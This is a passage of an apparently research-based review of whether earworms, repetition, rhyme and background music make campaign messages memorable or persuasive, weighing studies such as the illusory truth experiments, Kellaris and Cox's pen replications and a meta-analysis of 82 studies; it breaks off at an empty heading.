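An advertiser with two hundred generated jingles would want to know in advance which ones will stick. In *Dissecting an earworm*, Jakubowski, Finkel and colleagues (2016) used an online survey in which 3,000 people had named their most recent and most frequent earworms. Songs that had done well in the UK charts, or had been there recently, were named more often. To separate the effect of melody from that of popularity, the researchers took 100 songs that at least three people had named and matched each with a song that nobody had named but that was similar in chart success, age, artist and genre. They then had a computer program try to distinguish the two groups using the tempo and 82 measures of the melody.

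Three features helped the program identify earworms. Earworm tunes tended to have a common overall shape, such as a line that rises and then falls. Within that shape, the melody was more likely to climb or drop at an unusual rate, for example in large leaps. Earworm tunes were also somewhat faster, at 124 beats per minute compared with 116. Using these features, the program classified 125 of the 200 songs correctly (62.5%), compared with about 100 expected from guessing. Accuracy on new songs may be lower because, as *Dissecting an earworm* explains, the researchers chose the three features using all 200 songs before they tested the program on songs held out one at a time.

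This would help the campaign only a little. Suppose 40 of its 200 jingles would stick, and the program is equally accurate for those 40 and the other 160. The program would pick 25 of the 40 and 60 of the 160. About 29% of its choices would stick, compared with 20% of jingles picked at random. The researchers also left out television jingles, because they needed chart data. Jakubowski (2024) later pointed out that many jingles have the upbeat tempo typical of earworms, but the examples are a few famous adverts that people already remember.

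### Memory for what came with the music

The closest evidence that people could rehearse a message through an earworm comes from experiments with films. *Spontaneous mental replay of music improves memory for incidentally associated event knowledge* (Kubit and Janata, 2022) reports three experiments, each with 25 to 31 students according to UC Davis' account of the work, *That Song Is Stuck in Your Head*. The students first heard loops of unfamiliar music while doing tasks that demanded different amounts of attention and movement, to make some loops more likely than others to become earworms. A week later, they watched unfamiliar films with the loops as the soundtrack. They recalled as much of the films as they could straight afterwards, and again one to four weeks later, with the music as a prompt.

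The more often a loop had come back as an earworm, the more accurately students remembered the music and the more they recalled from the 30 seconds of film it had accompanied. When the earworms were frequent, students remembered the film's details after a week about as well as they had just after watching. Most students could say what they had typically been doing when the earworms occurred, but none mentioned thinking of the films at the time. If the earworms strengthened the memories, they apparently did so without the students noticing.

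The link could have other explanations. Kubit and Janata could make an earworm more or less likely, but not decide who got one. A student who found a scene gripping might have both remembered it well and had its music stuck in their head, without either causing the other. The students also had to estimate how often each earworm had occurred. Because the music played during the memory test, those who knew a tune better may have had a better cue, much as people in the telephone interviews remembered a commercial once they heard its jingle. A test in silence would show whether the memory of the film itself was stronger.

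Brain scans give some support to the idea that replay strengthens memory. Kubit, Margulis and colleagues (2025), in *Earworms, memory consolidation, and neural replay for recently heard music*, scanned 36 people and found that patterns of brain activity from music they had just heard recurred while they rested in silence. More replay made earworms more likely later. It also improved memory for the music over two days, but only for music that people had learned poorly at first.

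In *Music-evoked reactivation during continuous perception is associated with enhanced subsequent recall*, Williams, Margulis and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of people watching *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*. When a musical theme returned, it could revive brain activity from earlier scenes, and people with stronger reactivation tended to remember the film better the next day. But the theme was actually playing, so the study concerns music as a reminder and provides little evidence about earworms.

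A sung claim might benefit more than a film scene, because its words repeat with the tune. The driver can't replay "the buses run till dawn" without replaying the claim. But people can sing a line for years without thinking about what it means.

### Feelings about the song and attitudes to the message

No published study appears to have measured people's attitudes towards a message in an earworm they had. Liikkanen and Jakubowski sorted the studies in their review into four themes: what earworms are like, how they start and stop, how people differ, and which features of the music matter. None covers what people think of a message in the lyrics. Later experiments by Killingly and Lacherez and by Kubit and Janata tested memory, and the only opinions they reported were about the songs. Repeating a claim silently might make it seem truer, as hearing it again can, but this is also untested with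 earworms.

Most people find most of their earworms neutral or pleasant. In a study of 20 people, *Involuntary and voluntary recall of musical memories* (Jakubowski, Bashir and colleagues, 2018) found some evidence that a tune stirs stronger emotions when it comes to mind on its own than when the same person imagines it on purpose. However, the earworm always came first, so the tune may have had less effect the second time.

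*Sticky Tunes* (Williamson, Liikkanen and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier research in which around a third of people rated their earworms as disturbing or annoying. Disliked music and constant looping make earworms more unpleasant, according to Liikkanen and Jakubowski. A campaign that makes its jingle as sticky as possible may therefore irritate the people it hopes to win over, and nobody knows whether that irritation would make them think less of the toll.

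Williamson and colleagues classified 1,046 reports of how people respond to earworms, drawn from a Finnish and an English-language survey. Many people let the tune run its course or enjoy it. Those who want to get rid of it often try other music, and some keep a particular "cure" song (two people in the Finnish survey named Led Zeppelin's "Kashmir"). Others play the same song again, sometimes repeatedly, hoping this will end the earworm, and a streaming service's play records would not distinguish them from devoted fans.

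## Does remembering a message make people believe it?

The argument that catchy songs persuade assumes that a song makes people remember its message, and that remembering the message makes it seem true. Some evidence supports the second assumption, since people judge a claim truer if they have seen or heard it before, and possibly also if they have recalled it themselves. But most of this evidence comes from written trivia, the effect is often small, and nobody appears to have tested it with claims learned from songs.

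### The illusory truth effect

In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Students rated the statements that appeared in every session as truer each time, whether they were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") or false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) cites a meta-analysis that found a difference of d = 0.53 between truth ratings of repeated and new statements. It also cites an experiment in which the effect persisted despite a warning that the source was unreliable.

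The usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which the mind processes something. A statement is easier to take in the second time, and people take this ease as a sign that it is true. The habit is sensible as long as most of what people hear is true. Ease can have the same effect without repetition. Reber and Schwarz found that people rated statements as truer when the colour of the text made them easier to read.

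Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, describe another possible explanation: people remember a claim, forget where they met it, and attribute it to a more reliable source. If this is why repetition increases belief, the effect should grow over time as people forget sources, whereas an effect caused by fluency should shrink as fluency fades. The researchers showed trivia to 567 people and tested them immediately and after a day, a week and a month. On a scale from 1 to 7, repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The effect appeared at every delay but shrank over time, which fits fluency better, though the experiment was not designed to decide between the explanations. If songs work the same way, asking about belief straight after the music will overstate the effect a month later.

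### How much each repetition adds

Most experiments repeat a statement no more than three times, but a song can repeat a line more often than that in a single play. In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, 57 adults aged 35 or under read 32 little-known facts and rated how interesting they were. Each fact appeared 1, 9, 18 or 27 times in a session of about an hour. A week later, the participants rated the truth of these facts and 32 new ones.

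| Times shown the week before | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average truth rating (1 to 6) | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

The rating rose by 1.23 points in all. Half of that came from the first showing, after which the test was the second encounter. The next eight showings added 0.52 and the last eighteen only 0.09, and the differences beyond nine showings were not statistically significant. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of encounters adds about the same amount. Their first experiment, with 51 people and up to nine showings, produced a similar curve.

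The driver from the bridge example hears the claim about the buses forty times over ten mornings. If the curve also applies to songs, most of the effect on her belief would come from the first few choruses, and forty hearings would have little more effect than nine. But her hearings are spread over days, and the researchers expect spaced repetitions to have a larger effect than repetitions packed into an hour.

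Repetition can also make people suspicious. In an experiment by Koch and Zerback, people read a newspaper interview in which the founder of a microcredit scheme claimed one, three, five or seven times that such loans had reduced poverty. The researchers inferred two opposing effects from a statistical model. Repetition made the claim seem truer, but it also made readers think the speaker was trying to persuade them, which reduced their trust in the speaker and their belief in the claim. A campaign song is plainly an attempt to persuade. Listeners might forgive the repetition because they expect a chorus to repeat, but that is a guess.

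### Recalling a claim instead of rereading it

Someone with an earworm recalls the words from memory instead of hearing them again. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2010) compared retrieving a claim from memory with rereading it in *Remembering Makes Evidence Compelling*. They gave 257 people 24 claims, one of which was that the average person falls asleep in 12 minutes. People then judged a conclusion that each claim supported or undermined, such as that people usually fall asleep quickly. The researchers compared each judgement with the average judgement of people who had seen no claims, and measured how far it had shifted in the direction the claim supported.

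A control group saw each claim once, next to the conclusion. Two other groups first read the claims either once or three times, then saw them again next to the conclusions, for a total of two or four readings. The retrieval group read each claim once and later had to recall it while judging the conclusion.

Two readings had no significant advantage over one (d = 0.16), but four readings had a significant advantage (d = 0.51). Retrieval had the largest advantage over the control group (d = 0.74). It was also more effective than two readings (d = 0.48) and did not differ significantly from four.

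The experiment measured belief only indirectly. The researchers asked everyone to treat the claims as true, so the scores show how heavily people relied on a claim in their reasoning, which may differ from how much they believed it. Forgetting the details could also have strengthened people's conclusions, since someone who remembers only that people fall asleep fast might conclude more than someone looking at the number 12. But the retrieval group's memory was very good. They recognised 93% of the old claims and wrongly recognised 2% of new ones, a d-prime of about 3.5.

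If an earworm works like this kind of retrieval, having "and the buses run till dawn" stuck in someone's head for a few minutes could make the claim more convincing without the campaign playing the song again. Nobody appears to have tested this. Ozubko and Fugelsang's participants deliberately recalled whole claims to answer a question about them. An earworm comes to mind involuntarily, usually as a fragment, and the person may pay no attention to its meaning. The effect of repeated reading also levels off, which suggests that the hundredth silent repetition would add very little.

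### Rhyme and melody

Lyrics usually rhyme, and rhyme can make a sentence seem truer even on first reading. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) called this "rhyme as reason". In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), they showed people unfamiliar sayings that either rhymed or had been reworded so they didn't. People judged "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" to be a more accurate description of human behaviour than a version ending in "unmasks". The difference shrank when the researchers cautioned people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its content.

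Tonković and Marković (2025), in *Bez alata nema posla. Efekt rime u izrekama*, repeated the experiment with 153 young adults and 50 lesser-known Croatian proverbs. Under ordinary instructions, participants rated the accuracy of rhyming proverbs at 5.28 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.04 when a synonym removed the rhyme. Rewording proverbs that had never rhymed did not change their ratings, so the loss of the rhyme probably caused the drop.

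When people were told to ignore style, the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.09, but the drop was not statistically significant, so the study can't show whether such a warning works. The researchers also mention an experiment closer to jingles, in which Filkuková and Klempe found that people judged rhyming advertising slogans more persuasive and trustworthy than versions without rhyme.

Fluency may explain only part of rhyme's effect. *Rhyme as reason*, a conference abstract, reports that people found rhyming couplets more meaningful than non-rhyming versions, but their eye movements did not show that rhyme made the couplets easier to read in general. Differences in how long people spent on the rhyming words explained some of the effect on meaning.

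There is less evidence about melody. Thompson and Russo (2004), in *The attribution of meaning and emotion to song lyrics*, asked people to judge lyrics they heard sung, heard spoken or read as poetry. When the music was familiar, people found the sung words more meaningful than the spoken ones. In another experiment, people found the lyrics of unfamiliar songs more meaningful after hearing the songs repeatedly.

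This resembles the illusory truth effect, but a listener can find a line meaningful without believing it. The driver might find "the buses run till dawn" a moving description of the town at night and still expect the council to spend the money on a car park instead.

Thompson and Russo suggest that words and music become more closely joined in memory as a song grows familiar. Karbanova and Cui (2026) question whether the two are so tightly linked, because they found that music influenced how people interpreted songs more than lyrics did.

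Music might even weaken the illusory truth effect. *Is it all about the feeling?* reports an experiment in which repetition had less effect on truth ratings when people had another explanation for changes in how they felt. Listeners who attribute the pleasant ease of a chorus to its tune may be less likely to take that ease as a sign that the words are true, but this too is untested with songs.

### Reasons to doubt that repetition persuades

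Repetition has little effect on claims that people find hard to believe. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) showed 296 Americans conspiracy theories and false trivia that other people had found about equally implausible. Reading a statement once beforehand raised its average truth rating by 0.08 points for conspiracy theories and 0.15 points for trivia, on a scale from 1 to 6.

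*Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, 2022) tested the effect of repeating absurd claims, such as that elephants run faster than cheetahs. The 232 participants each read eight such claims five times, then rated those eight and eight new ones from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). New claims averaged −43.6 and repeated ones −41.2. Participants had read the repeated claims only minutes earlier and probably remembered them well, but still firmly rejected them.

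Only 53% of the participants rated the repeated claims as truer on average, while 28% rated them as less true. Each person rated only eight claims of each kind, so chance alone would lead some people to rate the repeated claims lower, and the result doesn't show that repetition backfired for 28% of people. A real reversal is still possible. The researchers cite earlier work by Corneille and colleagues in which repetition made people more likely to think a statement had been used as fake news on social media.

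The table converts the main results to points on a 0 to 100 scale, treating the steps on each original scale as equal.

| Experiment | Type of claim | Earlier exposures | Delay before rating | Rise in perceived truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassan and Barber | Plausible facts | 27 | One week | 25 |
| Hassan and Barber | Plausible facts | 1 | One week | 12 |
| Henderson and colleagues | Plausible trivia | 1 | None to one month | 6 |
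| Bowes and Fazio | False trivia | 1 | None | 3 |
| Bowes and Fazio | Conspiracy theories | 1 | None | 2 |
| Lacassagne and colleagues | Absurd claims | 5 | None | 2 |

The claim about night buses is neither obviously true nor absurd, and the driver first rated its likelihood at 35 out of 100. That rating therefore has more room to change than the rating for the claim about elephants. Aktepe and Heck (2025) likewise found in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* that the truth effect is usually larger for ambiguous claims.

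Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, found evidence against the idea that higher truth ratings are only superficial. If they were, the driver might find the bus claim familiar when a researcher reads it out but never use it in her own thinking. Mikell and Powell showed people false premises, such as that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903. Later, people judged other statements that followed from the premises or contradicted them, for example that the race continued during the world wars.

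In the first experiment, most of the 378 participants saw the premises in a true-or-false quiz, so they had no reason to believe them. Their later judgements still shifted towards what the premises implied. They even rated some true statements as less true when a premise contradicted them, which greater familiarity could not explain. The shift was larger in a second experiment, in which 286 people rated how interesting the premises were instead of how true they were.

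The evidence has gaps, however. In the first experiment's main planned test, the researchers found no evidence that people believed the premises themselves any more than new ones, which is odd if people had started to reason from them. The researchers also tested people in the same session and did not ask them to act on anything.

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Vellani and colleagues that measured something closer to behaviour. People were more likely to share statements they had seen before, apparently because they judged them more accurate. Sharing a statement is still very different from signing a petition for a toll. The paper also points out that most studies don't check whether repetition affects only truth ratings or also raises other ratings, such as liking. This is a serious problem with songs, because an evaluator could mistake a listener's growing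 fondness for the tune as growing belief in the words.

### What a memory score can tell an evaluator

The most memorable wording may not be the easiest to process. Bayes Business School's *New study reveals best words for brand slogans* describes research on 820 slogans. About 1,000 people rated how much they liked some of the slogans and later took a surprise recognition test. They preferred short slogans with common, abstract words, but were better at recognising long ones with unusual, concrete words and the brand name. For example, changing Toyota's "Get the feeling" to "Snag the sensation" made the slogan less likeable but more memorable.

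The researchers did not measure belief. But if fluency makes claims seem true, a campaign that chooses the jingle with the highest memory score could be choosing a less convincing one.

Suppose 80% of people who heard the bridge song can complete its chorus a week later, compared with 5% of a control group. The evaluator can conclude that most listeners learned and remembered the words, so if the song fails to persuade them, forgetting is unlikely to be the reason. But the score doesn't measure how much their beliefs changed or in which direction. A low score wouldn't rule out persuasion, since a claim can feel familiar, and therefore truer, to someone who no longer recalls hearing it.

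## Does music change attitudes?

Songs can shift the opinions people report, at least for a few minutes after listening, but the average effect is modest and much of it may come from the lyrics. When researchers keep the words the same and change only the music, listeners' feelings often change while their opinions barely move. There is the least evidence on adults' opinions about public policy, which is where a campaign would most want it.

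### The average across 82 studies

The broadest summary is a meta-analysis, a weighted average of the results of many studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Studies Examining the Effect of Music on Beliefs* (Carbone and Vandenbosch, 2023) covers 82 studies published between 1972 and 2021, with 22,059 participants. On average, people exposed to music held views closer to its message, with a correlation of r = 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. If ratings of the bridge toll have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of that size would raise average support by about 9 points.

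Carbone and Vandenbosch use "beliefs" to include attitudes, opinions and automatic associations, so their average can't show whether a song would change the driver's expectation that the toll will pay for night buses, her opinion of the toll, or both.

Results also vary a lot around the average. The last column of the table below gives the range within about two standard errors of each average. A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value because of chance.

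| Studies or results | Average r | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Political views (7 results) | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.21 to 0.45 |
| Brands and adverts (18 results) | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.11 to 0.29 |
| Sound alone (24 results) | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.31 |
| Lyrics (68 results) | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.35 |
| Music videos (62 results) | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
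| Adolescents (under 19) | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.10 to 0.58 |
| Young adults (19 to 25) | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.41 |
| Adults (over 25) | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.15 to 0.29 |

The intervals for political views, adverts and sound alone all include zero, so the data are compatible with music having no effect in those cases, but also with large effects. The seven political results come from only four studies. Applied to the toll, their interval runs from an 11-point fall in support to a 25-point rise, which is too wide to be of much use to a campaign manager.

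For the same reason, the table doesn't show that music works on some topics and fails on others. Among topics with more than one result, views about gender had the highest average effect (r = 0.24), twice the average for political views. But the political estimate is so uncertain that the true effect on political views could be as large or larger.

The difference between adolescents and adults is statistically significant. Adolescents' views tend to be less settled, and music matters more to their identity, so a larger effect on them is plausible. However, the comparison is between separate studies, and those with teenagers may also have involved different songs or topics. The driver and most of her fellow voters are over 25, the group with the smallest average effect.

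Most of the studies were too small. The median study had 137 participants, which gives about a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant effect if the true correlation is 0.17. Raising that chance to the usual standard of 80% would take about 270 participants. By that standard, 53% of the results came from samples too small to detect a correlation of 0.17, and 86.5% from samples too small to detect one of 0.10. Small studies that do find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, because only an unusually large estimate counts as significant in a small sample.

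Only one of the 82 studies was preregistered, meaning the researchers publicly recorded their plan before collecting data. Without such a record, readers can't tell whether researchers measured several outcomes and reported only the one that worked. Carbone and Vandenbosch looked for signs that journals had left out small studies with disappointing results and found none, but their test can't detect selective reporting within a study.

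They also caution against reading the average as the effect of music on beliefs, because people choose music that agrees with their views. This is a serious problem for the 12 surveys that questioned people once, but it matters less for the 67 experiments, in which the researchers chose the songs. However, people in an experiment have to listen to the song, whereas in daily life they can turn off a song they disagree with. Only three studies followed people over time, and none reported results in a form that could be included in the averages.

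Many of the experiments also did not isolate the effect of music, because they compared songs with different lyrics. Suppose one group hears a song about helping strangers, another hears a song about a party, and the first group gives more generous answers. This would show that a song's message matters, but a spoken version of the same lyrics might have worked just as well. To measure what the music adds, an evaluator needs to compare the same words with and without it.

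### How music could change an attitude

The simplest explanation is that a pleasant feeling transfers from the music to whatever accompanies it. If the driver hears a cheerful folk tune whenever the campaign mentions the toll, she may start to feel a little more cheerful about the toll. Psychologists call this classical conditioning. Conditioning requires no argument, so it should work with instrumental music as well as songs.

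Music may instead serve as a shortcut for people who aren't paying much attention. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory by the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo, people who care about a question weigh the arguments, while others rely on incidental cues, such as how they feel at the time. If this is right, the tune should affect a resident who never crosses the bridge more than someone who pays the toll twice a day. In the meta-analysis, the 15 results from studies using this theory averaged r = 0.15 with a standard error of 0.13, which is also compatible with no effect.

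Music could also distract people from thinking of objections. A driver who is following the tune may not work out that a toll of two dollars each way, 250 days a year, comes to a thousand dollars. But distraction would also make her less likely to notice good reasons for the toll, so it should make weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so. None of the experiments described below tested this directly.

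The effect may also depend on how well the music suits the message. Herget and Gunnermann, in *People Help the People*, trace this idea, called musical fit, to MacInnis and Park in 1991. Music that fits an advert is supposed to direct attention to the relevant parts and make the advert easier to take in. Herget and colleagues later developed a way to classify fit by comparing the music with the advert's story, product and intended audience. For example, a mournful cello piece might suit an advert's sad story but not its teenage audience.

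Studies have linked better fit between an advert and its music to more favourable opinions of the advert and brand, better memory and stronger intentions to buy. Other studies have found no effect or a negative one, possibly because researchers have defined fit in different ways. A campaign could use a music generator to cheaply tailor music to every story and audience, so it would be useful to know which findings to believe.

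### The pen experiments

*The Effects of Music in Advertising on Choice Behavior* (Gorn, 1982) is the most famous test of conditioning with music. Students saw a slide of a cheap pen, either light blue or beige, while hearing either music from the film *Grease* or Indian classical music, which they generally disliked. They then chose a pen to keep, and were almost three times as likely to choose the colour on the slide if they had heard the music they liked.

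Textbooks soon cited the experiment as proof that adverts could condition people's preferences. But the students knew the study was about music for a pen commercial, and they had to walk to one side of the room or the other to collect their pen. Some may have guessed what Gorn expected and gone along with it, which psychologists call a demand effect.

Kellaris and Cox's *The Effects of Background Music in Advertising* (1989) reported three attempts to reproduce the result. In the first, 299 students looked at slides of a yellow pen for a minute while listening to Mozart or to a piece by Milhaud, a twentieth-century composer. They rated the Mozart much higher, at an average of 6.0 out of 7, compared with 1.4 for the Milhaud. The students then took a pen from a box of yellow and white ones and used it to fill in a questionnaire. Unknown to them, the yellow pens wrote in blue and the white pens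 in black, so the researchers could tell from the ink which pen each student had chosen.

Another experiment used the Beatles' "Twist and Shout" and a raga by Ravi Shankar, which were closer to Gorn's music. About half of the 171 students followed Gorn's original procedure, and the others chose a pen from a mixed box. In the remaining experiment, the researchers played no music. They described Gorn's procedure to 136 students, asked them to imagine pleasant or unpleasant music, and had them choose a pen as if they had heard it.

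| Music and procedure | Chose the advertised pen after liked music | Chose it after disliked music |
|---|---|---|
| Mozart or Milhaud, mixed box | 89 of 158 (56%) | 83 of 141 (59%) |
| Beatles or Shankar, Gorn's procedure | 22 of 41 (54%) | 23 of 47 (49%) |
| Beatles or Shankar, mixed box | 25 of 43 (58%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Imagined music, Gorn's procedure | 45 of 70 (64%) | 24 of 66 (36%) |

The only large difference came from students who had heard no music. Of the 75 students in that experiment who were later asked to guess its purpose, 29% correctly said it was about the effect of music on the choice of pen. A demand effect could therefore have produced Gorn's result, but this doesn't prove that it did. A demand effect also can't easily explain why Gorn's procedure with real music produced a difference of only 5 percentage points in the later experiment.

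Among students who heard real music, 56% of those who heard music they liked chose the advertised pen, compared with 57% of the others. With 470 students, the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 10 percentage points to an increase of about 8 in the share choosing the advertised pen. An effect as large as Gorn's is very unlikely, but a small one is possible.

Kellaris and Cox also checked whether people grabbed a pen from the mixed box without looking, which would have hidden any effect. They had 56 people choose between an orange and a white pen, either from a mixed box or from opposite sides of a room. Choices didn't differ significantly between the two setups, and the people who took a pen from the box were, if anything, further from an even split.

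Later attempts had little more success. *Breakthrough or One-Hit Wonder?* (Vermeulen, Batenburg and colleagues, 2014) found no overall effect across three studies. *Effects of Music in Advertising* (Vermeulen and Beukeboom, 2015) then tested people individually instead of in groups, and found a weak effect for products that people choose without much thought and none for products that matter more to them. This pattern fits the theory that music influences people who aren't paying much attention. A toll on a daily commute is probably closer to the products that matter more.

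All these experiments tested whether hearing music once with a product is enough for conditioning. Kellaris and Cox point out that other researchers had found conditioning under more favourable conditions, so the failures don't show that it never happens. Someone who hears a campaign song every morning for a month would have many more chances to be conditioned than someone who hears a minute of Mozart once.

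### Changing the words and the music separately

To find out whether an effect comes from the lyrics or the music, researchers need to change one while keeping the other the same. Few have done so, partly because it usually means writing a song. For *Effects of prosocial lyrics and musical production elements* (2020), Ruth and Schramm composed a pop song, "We Need to Talk", with two sets of lyrics, one about helping others and one on a neutral theme. Each set had an acoustic and an electronic arrangement, with the same melody and harmonies throughout. The professional singer recorded the vocals over a third arrangement, so that neither of the two used in the experiment could affect his performance.

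The researchers randomly assigned 136 German students to one of the four versions. After listening once, the students wrote down their thoughts and rated their emotions. They also learned that some of them would win 30 euros in a raffle, and said how much of it they would give to a charity for people in poverty.

| Version | Empathy (1 to 5) | Share of possible winnings pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Helping lyrics, acoustic | 3.71 | 38% |
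| Helping lyrics, electronic | 2.89 | 42% |
| Neutral lyrics, acoustic | 2.19 | 37% |
| Neutral lyrics, electronic | 2.24 | 32% |

When the lyrics were about helping, students who heard the acoustic version felt considerably more empathy than those who heard the electronic one. With neutral lyrics, the arrangement made almost no difference. So the music strengthened a feeling that the words had already suggested, as the theory of musical fit would predict.

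The lyrics had a small effect on the students' thoughts. On average, 6% of the thoughts the students listed after the helping lyrics were about helping, compared with none after the neutral lyrics. The arrangement had no significant effect on these thoughts.

Neither the lyrics nor the choice of acoustic or electronic version clearly affected the pledges. Students who heard the helping lyrics pledged an average of 40% of their possible winnings, compared with 35% for the others, but individual pledges varied so much that chance could easily explain the gap. The true effect of the lyrics could be anywhere between about −6 and 17 percentage points. Average pledges for the acoustic and electronic versions differed by only one percentage point. Students who felt more empathy didn't pledge more, so an evaluator could not have used the emotion ratings to predict pledges.

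Other experiments have found effects on behaviour. Herget and Gunnermann showed 114 people, mostly students, an advert for a British charity with one of two pop songs in the background. Those who heard the song with lyrics about helping were more likely to donate some of the money they received for taking part. But the songs differed in both music and lyrics, so either could have caused the effect.

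Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Ruth and Schramm describe a field study by Jacob and colleagues in which restaurant customers left larger tips when the background songs had lyrics about helping than when they had neutral lyrics or there was no music. In another, by Ruth, customers bought more fair-trade products. Neither result shows that the songs changed anyone's attitude. Niven's study of telephone hold music found no specific effect of lyrics about helping.

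In an Israeli experiment, 100 people heard the opening verses of three patriotic or three protest songs, then rated statements, including one that music like this made them proud to be Israeli. Right-wing and centrist participants reported more pride after the patriotic songs than after the protest songs, but left-wing participants showed no significant difference. When 78 other people read texts expressing similar ideas, the effect of the text did not depend significantly on the reader's politics.

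This might mean that music appeals to people's political identity in a way that text doesn't. But the patriotic songs were very familiar (6.5 out of 7 on average), while the texts were new. The texts also used different words, and only 16 of their readers were right-wing, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference. The questions were about reactions to "songs like these", and pride in a familiar anthem is different from a change of opinion. If the result holds, it suggests a campaign song would mostly excite people who already agree with it.

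### Music in political videos

In most political videos, the narration, text or pictures convey the message and the music plays in the background. This makes the music's effect easier to isolate, because researchers can remove or replace the music without changing anything else.

In *Testing the Political Effects of Color and Music in Broadcast News* (Clark, 2023), 847 people in California watched one of five versions of a neutral news video about homelessness. The control version had no music, one version had sad music, one had scary music, and the other two had red or blue title graphics. Scary music increased negative emotions by about 0.28 standard deviations. The increase with sad music was about 0.21, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

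The mood of the music was a poor predictor of its effects. People who heard scary music were more likely to report strong sadness (65%) than those who heard sad music (58%). Clark had expected scary music to make people see homelessness as a threat to public safety. Instead, 72% of the people who heard it agreed that homelessness can be prevented, compared with 59% of the control group. This was one of many comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume how a track will influence people from the way it sounds.

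Clark also asked about seven housing policies, such as rent control. Overall support was about 0.19 standard deviations higher with sad music than without music, or about 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, but the difference was not significant. For the three local policies alone, the difference was slightly larger and significant only at the looser 10% level. Clark compared four versions with the control on three policy scores, so about one of the twelve comparisons should have reached that level by chance if the music and graphics had no effect. Two did, one for sad music and one for red graphics.

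The effect of sad music on people's views of local policies no longer passed even the looser threshold when Clark adjusted for their party, home ownership, political knowledge and emotions. Adjusting for emotions is questionable, though. If sad music makes people support rent control by making them feel worse about homelessness, the adjustment removes part of the effect. Clark concluded that the music had influenced policy preferences, but the evidence is only strong enough to suspect that it did.

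In a later experiment, *Soundtracking Policy*, Clark (2026) added background music to two real social media videos, one about homelessness and the other showing arrests by the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE. The music increased emotional responses and sympathy for the people in the homelessness video, but not in the ICE video. It made both videos seem more credible and more worth sharing, but had no significant effect on support for related policies in either case.

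The effect on credibility could matter even though policy support didn't change. Viewers may be more likely to believe the claims in a video that seems more credible, and a video they want to share may reach more people. But the ratings alone don't show that viewers believed any particular claim or shared the video.

*Striking a Chord with Voters* (Alpert-Wisnia, 2026), an honours thesis at Emory University, tested music in political adverts in an online experiment in February 2026. Some viewers heard an advert's original music, and others heard popular music associated with their own party or the opposing one. The choice of music had no significant effect on viewers' feelings, their opinion of the candidate or their memory of the advert.

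The best evidence that background music can persuade comes from *Investigating How Music Affects Persuasion, Engagement, and Emotion in Data Videos* (Gomasta, Jasim and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 257 people watched an animated video about the global water crisis, which lasted under two minutes and had no narration. One group watched it in silence, a second heard its original, fairly generic music, and a third heard a soundtrack that a professional composer had written to emphasise its messages. Everyone answered the same three questions before and after watching, and the researchers had preregistered their main analyses.

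All three groups moved towards the video's message. Those who heard the original music moved about 8 points further on a 0 to 100 scale than those who watched in silence (95% interval about 2 to 14). The custom soundtrack had an estimated effect of about 5 points, but its interval included zero. The effects of the two soundtracks did not differ significantly.

The researchers describe the outcome as a change in attitude, but at least part of it was a change in belief, since one question was whether limiting plastic use can help with the water crisis.

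The researchers also removed 14 people who failed a sound check, which only the two music groups had to pass. People who fail a sound check may be less attentive to a video, so removing them could have made the music look slightly more effective. But 14 people are probably too few to account for the whole result.

### How to read the conflicting results

The results conflict less than they appear to. The 2023 homelessness experiment found no significant effect of sad music on policy support, but its data are compatible with anything from a 1-point fall to an 11-point rise, on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. That range includes both zero and the 8-point effect in the water video, so the two experiments together don't establish whether background music typically adds several points or nothing.

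The topics may explain part of the difference. Gomasta and colleagues deliberately avoided polarising subjects. Few people favour wasting water, so participants could accept the message without giving up a position they cared about. People's views on immigration enforcement or political candidates are usually tied to a party, and a minute of music is unlikely to outweigh years of loyalty. In Clark's first experiment, the gap in policy support between Republicans and Democrats was about four times the estimated effect of sad music. The bridge toll probably falls in between, since it is a local question with no obvious party line but costs some residents money.

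The experiments also give little support to the idea that music persuades by making people more emotional. In the two homelessness videos, music made people feel more without clearly changing what they wanted the government to do. Music made the water video more persuasive, but viewers who heard it reported emotions that were no stronger, and possibly weaker, than those of viewers who watched in silence. An evaluator who measured only emotional responses would probably have concluded that the water video worked best without music.

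How well the music fits the content doesn't explain all the results either. It can explain why Ruth and Schramm's students felt more empathy after the acoustic song. But the water video's composer planned the music moment by moment to match the content, and people found the result less engaging than the generic track.

An effect of more than a few points would therefore be surprising for an adult who hears music once behind a political message, but an effect of two or three points is entirely possible, and most of these experiments would have missed it. The effect of a generated campaign song is harder to predict. In the video experiments, people could follow the message without the music, whereas the bridge song's claim about the buses is in its lyrics. Participants also heard the music once or for a few minutes, and no experiment here tested whether an adult's opinion of a policy changes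 after hearing the same chorus on ten mornings.

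## Does hearing a message persuade more than reading it?

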